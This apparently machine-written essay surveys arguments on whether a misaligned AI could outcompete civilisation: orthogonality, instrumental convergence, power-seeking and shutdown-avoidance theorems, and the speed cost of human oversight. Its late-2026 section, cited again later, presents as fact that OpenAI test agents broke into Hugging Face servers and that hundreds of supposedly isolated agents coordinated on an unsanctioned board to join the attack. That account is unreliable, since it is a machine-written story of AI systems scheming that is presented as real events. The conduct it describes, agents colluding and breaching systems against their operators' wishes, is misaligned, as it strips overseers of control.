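# Could a Misaligned AI Outcompete Human Civilisation? The Capability Arguments and the Evidence

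## What the question asks

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to describe what might follow if well-meaning programmers made a bad mistake in the goal of a superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The machine would turn the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal. It would harm people without malice, because they depend on the matter and energy that the factories would use up. The example has become the standard illustration of an arbitrary objective, a goal with no built-in tie to human welfare. It also raises the question of whether an AI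 with a goal that nobody intended could become more capable than human civilisation, including the AI systems that people build to serve them.

The paperclip maximiser is meant as an illustration, not a forecast. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, explains that paperclips suited the purpose because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike a cure for cancer, stir no strong feelings. It traces the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since said that many readers wrongly took the story to be about people giving an AI a foolish instruction. He meant an AI that people train towards one goal but that ends up with another, one that looks random from the outside. Both versions describe a very able machine with a useless goal, so the difference matters little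 for the question of capability.

A bigger limitation is that the story assumes the machine's power. Bostrom begins with a superintelligence, says it would plausibly be very powerful and quite possibly unrivalled, and then asks what it would do with a bad goal. The paperclip story therefore gives readers who doubt that intelligence would bring that much power no reason to change their minds.

### Terms

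An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions or plans for those that score best by some objective. A route planner, for example, compares routes and returns the fastest. A system is goal-directed if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it steers towards some outcome, even when the obstacles change. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits openings whatever its opponent tries. They describe it as "wanting" to win. Kraus (2025) points out in a review of the book, titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, that the word carries no claim about emotions.

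A misaligned AI's effective goal, the one its behaviour serves, differs from what its developers or users intended. This goal can be arbitrary, or it can be close to something people value. One of the Alignment Forum's examples is an AI that maximises smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, by reshaping human faces.

Tool AI gives answers or designs and leaves people to act on them, while an agent takes action itself. Bostrom thought that specialised superintelligences might be feasible for restricted problems, but that a general one could make its own plans and would be better described as an agent. An agent is not necessarily misaligned. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and that has no wish to free itself.

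An AI would outcompete human civilisation if it ended up with most of the control over resources and decisions, whether by force, trade or faster growth. This is a weaker condition than killing everyone, since people could stay alive, and even grow richer, while machines came to make the decisions that shape their future.

### Capability, with misalignment assumed

Arguments about AI takeover often fail to separate the claim that an AI would turn out misaligned from the claim that a misaligned AI would win. Kraus considers each claim separately and finds neither settled. Holden Karnofsky similarly separates them in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then considers what would happen. The systems he imagines have roughly human abilities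 in research and planning, so the question of who would win can arise with AI well short of superintelligence.

The capability question takes misalignment as given. An AI that is very likely to go wrong could be too weak for it to matter much, and one that is very unlikely to go wrong could be unstoppable if it did. Evidence about how often training produces unintended goals therefore does not show whether a misaligned AI could outcompete human civilisation.

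The answer depends partly on how much misalignment we assume. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book's online resources that people would not know how to steer any highly capable AI well enough to keep it on their side, and that the AIs might coordinate with one another and leave people out. Assuming this settles much of the question in advance, because people would then have no AI of their own. Assuming one misaligned AI, or one family of them, leaves the question open. Kraus replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that alignment may be easier than they think, and that even imperfect alignment might prevent widespread collusion.

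### Four questions in one

The overall question contains at least four others, and a person can consistently answer yes to some and no to the rest:

1. Can high capability go with any goal?
2. Does pursuing a goal autonomously make a system more capable than systems built to serve people?
3. Does greater cognitive ability turn into control over a civilisation?
4. Would people with their own AI keep up?

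Whether a capable system could have any goal depends partly on what intelligence means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Using that definition, he defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Someone who counts moral insight as part of intelligence will be slower to agree, but would still face the possibility of a machine that plans very well without that insight.

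The question about autonomy compares an agent that pursues its own goal with an equally able agent that pursues an assigned one while people check its work. This is easy to confuse with comparing agents and tools. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training a system to succeed also trains it to "want" things, in the sense that the chess engine Stockfish "wants" to win. Kraus notes that businesses are already building more autonomous systems because they expect them to be useful and profitable. If that is right, agents may well beat tools, but people can have agents working for them too. Any advantage for the misaligned agent would then have to come from something other than agency itself, such as skipping the checks.

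The simplest argument that intelligence leads to control comes from AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety. It argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter, and would still win against an equal number of chimpanzees working together. Similarly, nobody can predict which moves the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would use to beat an amateur, but he would certainly win. The site says the argument works only where the space of strategies is large and complex enough to hide surprisingly good ones. It says the real world meets this condition, and lists routes to control such as building wealth, persuading people, breaking into computers and developing new weapons.

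The chess comparison leaves out unequal resources, however, because both players start with the same pieces. Carlsen with a king and a pawn would lose to a competent amateur with a full set. An AI would start on computers that other people own and can switch off, and much of the dispute is about how far skill could make up for that. Kraus objects that "intelligence is not the same as power". He lists obstacles people could create, including better security for the files that make up a model, stricter controls at biology laboratories, and cheap AI monitors that read a more capable system's outputs and messages. He also doubts how quickly even a superintelligence could do the science that new weapons require, though he grants that better simulations and better-designed experiments could speed it up greatly.

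The last question is what opposition a misaligned AI would face. Kraus observes that by the time a superintelligence appears, there could be billions of highly competent AI agents as well as billions of people, and many of them might act to stop any single agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful. In the online *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair".

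For a misaligned AI to outcompete civilisation, high capability has to be compatible with an unintended goal, that capability has to give the AI control, and the AI that people use has to fail to stop it. An advantage from autonomy would help but is not necessary, since an AI no better than its rivals might win through a head start. Because all three conditions are required, a person can accept everything Bostrom wrote about paperclips and still expect people to prevail. A person can also doubt that intelligence will grow explosively and still expect AI to win. The Alignment Forum's editors describe a route without such growth, in which society automates more and more of itself and the first AI of roughly human generality takes over the rest with some fairly narrow trick.

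The answer also depends on who the opponent is. "Human-designed systems" can mean institutions such as companies, armies and the scientific community, or it can mean AI built to serve people. Bostrom denied that corporations or the scientific community are superintelligences. He argued that they can do things no individual could, but are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do much worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. A superintelligence would have a clear advantage over such institutions, at least in speed and coordination. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and describe artificial superintelligence as smarter than humanity collectively, which makes it almost true by definition that it would outthink unaided institutions. The realistic rival is AI-assisted humanity, meaning people and institutions together with the AI systems that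 work under their direction. Its abilities would rise as AI improved, and no definition settles whether a superintelligence would outcompete it.

### A short history

The worry is about as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing (1951) supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1966) argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Good was hopeful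 about such a machine and opened by saying that human survival depends on building one early, but he said it would be valuable only if it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Neither of them said much about what the machines would be trying to do. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. In 2012 Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience. Yudkowsky and Soares put the case most bluntly in 2025. They titled their chapter on a conflict between people and a superintelligence "We'd Lose", and they compare humanity's position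 to that of a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

By October 2026 no developer had shown that it had built a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but AI systems had gone well beyond answering questions. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents can evidently coordinate at considerable scale against their operators' wishes. The economy, however, still runs largely on human work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment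 Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. This is a sizeable effect on one group, but it is far from machines controlling most resources.

### What could count as evidence

No one has watched a misaligned AI compete with a civilisation, so all the evidence is indirect. Philosophy and mathematics can show what is possible and what follows from stated premises, but not whether those premises describe real machines. Bostrom notes in a footnote that his thesis holds most combinations of intelligence and goal to be logically possible, without addressing how easy they would be to build. Economic and technical models replace "much smarter" with quantities, such as how much faster research goes when the researchers are faster. These models help show which assumption drives a result, but any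 errors in their inputs carry through to their results.

History offers real contests between stronger and weaker parties, but in none of them had the losing side designed its opponent. Analogies are also easy to make, and Kraus gives an example in which neither side's comparison settles much. Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence is harder to handle than nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons do not copy or improve themselves. A critic can answer that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives, while AI descends from fairly harmless chat assistants.

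Experiments have the advantage of measuring actual systems against actual people. For instance, researchers can track an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But the tasks have to be short enough to run and clear enough to score, so the results don't show by themselves whether an AI could run a civilisation. Incidents outside the laboratory can show that a behaviour happens, but they are a poor guide to how often, because the public hears only about cases that someone detected and disclosed.

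Scenario studies test whether a sequence of events is plausible, and the least plausible part is often how the defenders behave. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus finds this unrealistic. If a scenario works only when everyone is careless, its outcome depends more on that carelessness than on the AI's intelligence.

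Experts can draw on all of this at once, including knowledge that nobody has written down, but their hopes, fears and professional loyalties can also influence their opinions. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. An estimate like that, or an equally confident one near zero, is about as credible as the reasons its author can give for it.

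## Does capability depend on the goal? Arguments from philosophy and mathematics

A misaligned AI could outcompete civilisation only if a highly capable AI can have a goal that nobody intended. Philosophers and mathematicians can examine whether this is possible without knowing how anyone will build the AI. They have also asked whether agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. If so, the specific unintended goal an AI ended up with might matter less.

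### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's case for the orthogonality thesis is that a planner needs some standard for ranking plans, and the same methods of prediction and search work with many different standards. He compares this to David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On Hume's view, an agent could learn every fact and still want what it wanted at the start. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without acquiring them.

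The philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is cannot function at all. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent. He claims that highly intelligent agents with more or less any other final goal can exist.

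He argues mainly from what someone who denies this would have to believe. Suppose no efficient agent could have a certain goal G. Then a human society that tried to build an efficient agent with goal G would have to fail, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive. A society that pursued G itself would also have to fail, even if some powerful being had promised it great rewards for succeeding. That is very hard to believe, given how effectively people pursue odd goals when paid to.

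This supports a weak form of the thesis, that such minds are possible. A stronger form would be that they are no harder to build than minds with goals we like. Armstrong partly supports the stronger form. If an AI's design keeps its utility function (a numerical score for each outcome) separate, programmers can replace that function without changing the rest. But neural networks have no separate utility function, and he accepts that his arguments do not prove the thesis for the AI that people could actually build. For such AI, he argues only that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals extremely little.

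Bostrom thinks useless goals are easier to build into an AI than useful ones. For example, he expects that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. This is plausible if a programmer has to write down the goal, because "calculate pi" is simpler to specify than "human welfare". It is less clearly right for a neural network that learns from human writing and human feedback. Such training might produce roughly human concerns fairly easily, while a pure interest in pi could be difficult to instil. Whether the strong form holds is an open empirical question, and human values could turn out to be either harder or easier to instil than other goals. The weak form is close to certain, and it is enough here because the capability question assumes misalignment.

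### Intelligence with the goal as an input

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, reviewed dozens of definitions of intelligence and arrived at one that leaves the goal open: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. One could instead define intelligence to include having sensible goals. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives their definition a mathematical form. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice and change its guess.

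They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here E is the set of all environments μ that a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in nearly all the others.

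In this formula, the environment supplies the reward, and the agent's score depends on how much reward it collects. A complicated rule for handing out rewards makes the environment more complex and so reduces that environment's weight in the score, but it makes no difference whether the rewards are for curing diseases or for making paperclips.

The formula does assume an agent that will pursue whatever reward it meets. A very able paperclip maximiser that ignored the rewards could score badly, so the definition alone does not establish that an agent with one fixed goal can be highly capable. Armstrong fills this gap by observing that any measurable goal can be turned into a reward signal for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which has the highest possible score on the measure. AIXI would then pursue that goal as well as any agent could. However, no real computer can run AIXI, and nobody can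 compute the measure exactly. These results concern what is possible in principle and give little indication of what it would take to build a real system.

### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem that seems to count against the idea of general intelligence. They showed that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem of a certain kind. Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize. If all eight possible arrangements are equally likely, each box has a prize half the time, and opening one gives no information about the others. No order of opening the boxes is better than any other, so a cleverer searcher has no advantage.

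The theorem depends on giving every arrangement equal weight. If neighbouring boxes always match, only two arrangements remain, and a searcher who opens one box knows what is in the others. Learning works when the future resembles the past or one place resembles another. Our world is full of such regularities, since otherwise neither science nor animal learning would work. Legg and Hutter account for these regularities by giving simple environments more weight. They justify the weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

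*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the justification based on Occam's razor. This is a fair objection to the formula as a universal standard, but the reply to the no-free-lunch theorem needs only the weaker premise that the actual world has structure a learner can exploit. The theorem applies to human brains and scientific institutions as much as to machines, so it cannot show that people would keep an advantage.

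### Two kinds of intelligence?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept one reading of the orthogonality thesis but still think the argument for existential risk fails. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that people could not control it. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first premise relies on general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, while the second relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

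They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. They argue that a generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see that this was pointless. An agent with only instrumental intelligence would not do this, but they doubt that it would escape human control. Their example is AlphaZero, which plays Go far better than any person but poses no threat because it does not represent anything beyond the board.

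The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the standard argument still holds. He seems to be right, because an agent can reflect on a goal without being bound to change it. People usually revise a goal because it conflicts with something else they care about, and an agent that cared only about sand would find no such conflict. Müller and Cannon are right that humans sometimes revise their goals on reflection, but the risk argument requires only the possibility that a capable AI would not.

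The AlphaZero example has also become less convincing. It relied on the gap between skill at a game and skill in the world. AI agents now write software and work across many different computer systems, and those in the Hugging Face incident broke into servers that their operators had never meant them to touch. Whether or not such agents can reflect morally, their instrumental skill now extends beyond games. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

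### Would a very intelligent agent see what is good?

Moral realists believe that there are facts about what is good that don't depend on anyone's opinions. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover these facts, as it would discover facts of physics, and act on them. Armstrong found this view common enough to need an answer. One of his examples is András Kornai, who starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that, to be consistent, every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents.

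Bostrom allows that the realist may be right that there are moral facts and that anyone who fully grasps them is motivated by them. He replies that an agent could still be superb at prediction and planning while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them fully. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man might still be excellent at planning, including arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

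This succeeds as a defence of possibility but does less to show what real systems would be like. If moral understanding tends to come with general learning, most very capable AI systems might have it, and amoral ones would be rare. But understanding may not be enough, since a good confidence trickster understands his victims' interests very well. To rule out a capable misaligned AI, the realist has to show that intelligence reliably brings moral motivation as well as moral knowledge. Even then, people might not like the result. Müller and Cannon mention in passing that the most ethical course might be to end the human species.

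In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor defends a position between independence and convergence, which she calls "obliqueness". She argues that real minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. Agents form goals using their concepts, and learning changes those concepts. For example, someone who lives to please the spirits of the river will have to rethink that purpose after learning that there are none. Bostrom mentions the same problem in a footnote, noting that an agent whose picture of the world changes may need to translate its goal into the new terms. There may be several reasonable translations.

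Abilities also depend on goals. Computer scientists know fast methods for finding the shortest route between two towns, but no fast method for finding the longest route that never passes the same junction twice. An agent with the second goal would need different skills, and might achieve less with the same computing power. Taylor's view is therefore more realistic than the view that intelligence and goals are independent. It offers only limited comfort, because it gives no reason to expect goals to drift towards human welfare as intelligence grows. An AI that started with a good goal could also drift away from it as it became more intelligent.

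### Why many goals call for the same means

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, we could partly predict what a superintelligence would do even if it could have almost any goal. Bostrom lists five things that would help with a very wide range of goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent that places no value on its own survival still has reason to survive if it wants something done in the future.

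Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the agent gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop. However, Bostrom notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources or that faces competitors of similar strength.

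Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second lets the agent choose among outcomes B, C and D. If we know nothing about the agent's preferences, we have no reason to expect it to favour one outcome over another. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent will choose the second door three times in four, because three of the four outcomes are behind it. With 99 outcomes behind the second door, it would choose that door 99 times in 100.

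However, the agent itself must choose among B, C and D. Suppose the value of each outcome is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If chance picked among B, C and D, the agent would prefer each door half the time. If the agent picks, but going through the second door reduces the outcome's value by 0.1, the probability that it takes that door falls from 75% to about 65%. A reduction of 0.25 lowers it to almost exactly 50%.

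The calculation also assumes that we know nothing about which outcome the AI favours. A developer who trains an AI to accept being switched off is trying to make it favour A, and the three-in-four figure no longer applies to the extent that the developer succeeds.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extend this kind of reasoning to agents that act over many steps. They use Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of states, actions that move the agent between states (possibly with some randomness), and a reward for being in each state. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there:

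$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

V* is the most reward the agent could expect to collect starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and averages the result over many possible reward functions R. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move for good to one other state has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

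Turner and colleagues then prove that, when one action leads to a set of possible futures that contains a copy of the futures behind another action, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the other one. This is true because each version that favours the action with fewer options can be paired with one that favours the action with more, by exchanging the rewards of matching states.

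Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. They represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could stay indefinitely in many other states, then avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run possibilities. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most ways of scoring the game, including ones unrelated to the real score.

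The theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite models whose state the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues say that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complex settings. They give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They also point out that their count gives every shuffled version of a reward function equal weight, whereas designers try to pick a good one. They reply that it may be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking, but this is a conjecture about engineering that no theorem supports.

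A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), removes the requirement of optimality. It covers a wide range of retargetable decision procedures, meaning those that aim at different outcomes when their parameters change. This is an improvement, since no one expects AI to be perfectly optimal. But its argument still relies on counting parameter settings, and training does not choose among those at random.

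### The critics and a partial defence

Several philosophers think these arguments do not justify fears of catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports that David Thorstad concluded that the theorems do not show what their proponents claim. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some means are useful for most goals, such as keeping one's desires intact, but does not count power among them. He also warns that if "power" just means the ability to get what you want at no cost, then power is useful by definition, and we learn nothing about AI by saying so. The convergence thesis is about means that promote a goal, and Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the usual philosophical accounts of what it is to promote a goal do not lead to the alarming conclusions.

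Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the thesis. He considers agents that face a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He assumes very little about their goals, mainly that no outcome is more likely than another to be a favourite. He counts one position as giving an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

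An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another offers and more. If the position widens the agent's control in every direction, as having money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually offers more than death in this sense, because a living agent could get roughly the same outcome as a dead one by doing nothing. Unlike the results of Turner and colleagues, these results do not depend on a particular kind of reward.

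But most real options open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such cases and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. The example in his proof can be illustrated with four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

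| The agent's preferences | Expected utility of ruling one outcome out | Expected utility of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Ranking the two options by how much power they give therefore can't predict both choices.

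Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost anything it likes. Almost any goal would make such power attractive, unless the attempt would require great sacrifices or the agent already expects to do very well without it. In a world where many parties hold power and none could dominate, the thesis may have little predictive value. This limits its use for the capability question, because the prediction that an AI would try to take control is most secure if the AI could probably succeed, and whether it could is what we are trying to find out.

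He also leaves open how far seeking power means taking it from others. If a group of friends will order whatever pizza any one of them suggests, each has complete power over the order and nobody has lost any. Parties compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. People and a misaligned AI would probably compete in this way because their goals conflict, but the theorems do not prove that they would.

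### Does capability force an agent to be coherent?

Tarsney's results assume that agents maximise expected utility. People often defend this assumption with coherence theorems, which connect consistent preferences to maximising some utility function. The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a dollar for each trade up. Starting with cherries, it pays a dollar for bananas, another for apples and a third to get cherries back. It has lost three dollars, and a trader can repeat the process until the agent has no money left. Capable agents would supposedly learn to avoid such losses, and so come to behave like expected-utility maximisers.

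Elliott Thornley objects that avoiding the losses does not require this. His objection concerns agents with gaps in their preferences, for whom some options are neither better nor worse than each other nor exactly equal. For example, an agent might have no preference between a holiday and a painting, and still have none if the holiday were worth ten dollars less. It might then swap the holiday for the painting, and the painting for the slightly worse holiday. But it can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Its preferences still have the gap, so no single utility function describes them. Adam Bales likewise argues that the need to avoid exploitation does not show that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility. Tarsney is also sceptical of the coherence argument, although his own framework uses its conclusion.

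Bostrom had noticed a more practical weakness, which is that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having somewhat inconsistent beliefs, and may save effort by not fixing them. So agents probably face some pressure to be consistent, particularly if they trade or compete, but it may leave them well short of the mathematical ideal.

An arbitrary goal neither prevents an AI from being capable nor makes it more capable. Even a perfectly coherent agent need not have an arbitrary goal, or one that conflicts with human control. An AI could consistently prefer to do what its operators have approved, and this preference would not let anyone pump money out of it. Computing power, information and money are as useful to an AI trying to cure cancer for its operators as to one trying to make paperclips, and Legg and Hutter's formula gives no extra credit for either goal.

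## Would autonomous optimisers beat AI directed by people? Theoretical arguments

An AI pursuing an arbitrary goal without people might have an advantage over AI that serves them. AI that serves people has to find out what they want, wait while they check its work and help to keep them alive. A rival without these duties could be faster, more ruthless or cheaper to run. Theorists disagree about whether the difference would be large enough to decide a contest.

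### Agents against tools

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. In most software, working out the best action and carrying it out are separate steps, so programmers can leave out the second. Karnofsky expected general AI to take this form by default, and thought it would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

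In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agent AIs would outcompete tool AIs. An agent can do anything a tool can by limiting itself to giving answers, so the best possible agent can't be worse than the best possible tool, and it will be better wherever actions help. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time to benefit from exploration.

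The freedom to act can also improve a system's answers. Suppose a system has to learn the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. It needs about a thousand test results at random temperatures to find the threshold to within a degree, but only ten if it chooses each test itself, because it can then halve the remaining range every time. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a similar case. Its developers first trained it on records of human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the records did not contain.

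Gwern counts many things as actions, including choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to think and how to design a neural network. A system could do all of these and still have no aim beyond answering the question it was given. A chemist can let an AI choose the next experiment and then decide what to do with the results. The argument is therefore good evidence that autonomous optimisers would beat AI that passively answers questions, but much weaker evidence that they would beat AI that acts under people's direction. In principle, removing a restriction from an agent can't lower the best score it could reach, but this doesn't tell us how much a given restriction lowers that score.

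Gwern expected constant pressure to replace tools with agents, because customers want tasks done rather than good advice on how to do them. This forecast has held up well, and companies are building agents because users want them. Yudkowsky and Soares report in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that in July 2025 two OpenAI researchers said they had used the company's latest agent to train a better version of itself.

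### What a human check costs

The other half of Gwern's case is that people are slow. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. If human checks take a fraction h of the original time, and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, of which people spend 10 checking. If an AI does the other 90 hours of work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 hours. The whole job then takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9 times faster. Even if the AI's part took no time, the checking would still take 10 hours, so the job could be at most 10 times faster.

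| Share of original time spent on checks | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest is 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

A rival that skipped the human checks would get the full speed-up. If the checks take 10% of the original time, the rival would be about 11 times faster than the supervised system when AI is 100 times faster than people, and about 101 times faster when AI is 1,000 times faster. A fixed human check therefore puts the supervised system further behind as AI gets faster.

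In Gwern's example of automated share trading, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed. Human checks can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

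Human oversight is an unusually large disadvantage in chess and share trading, however, because nothing else in them is slow. Suppose that human checks take up 10% of a project's original time, physical work such as growing cells or pouring concrete takes another 10%, and the remaining 80% is thinking that AI makes 100 times faster. The project becomes 4.8 times faster with the checks and 9.3 times faster without them. The unsupervised project is then only about twice as fast as the supervised one, rather than 11 times as fast, because it also has to wait for the physical work.

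People can also spend less time on checks by approving a plan instead of every step, inspecting a random sample, or having other AI systems do most of the inspecting. Each option means trusting AI more, which makes it more likely that a problem goes unnoticed. Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow the move to full autonomy, but expects the pressure towards it to continue.

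### Many services in place of one agent

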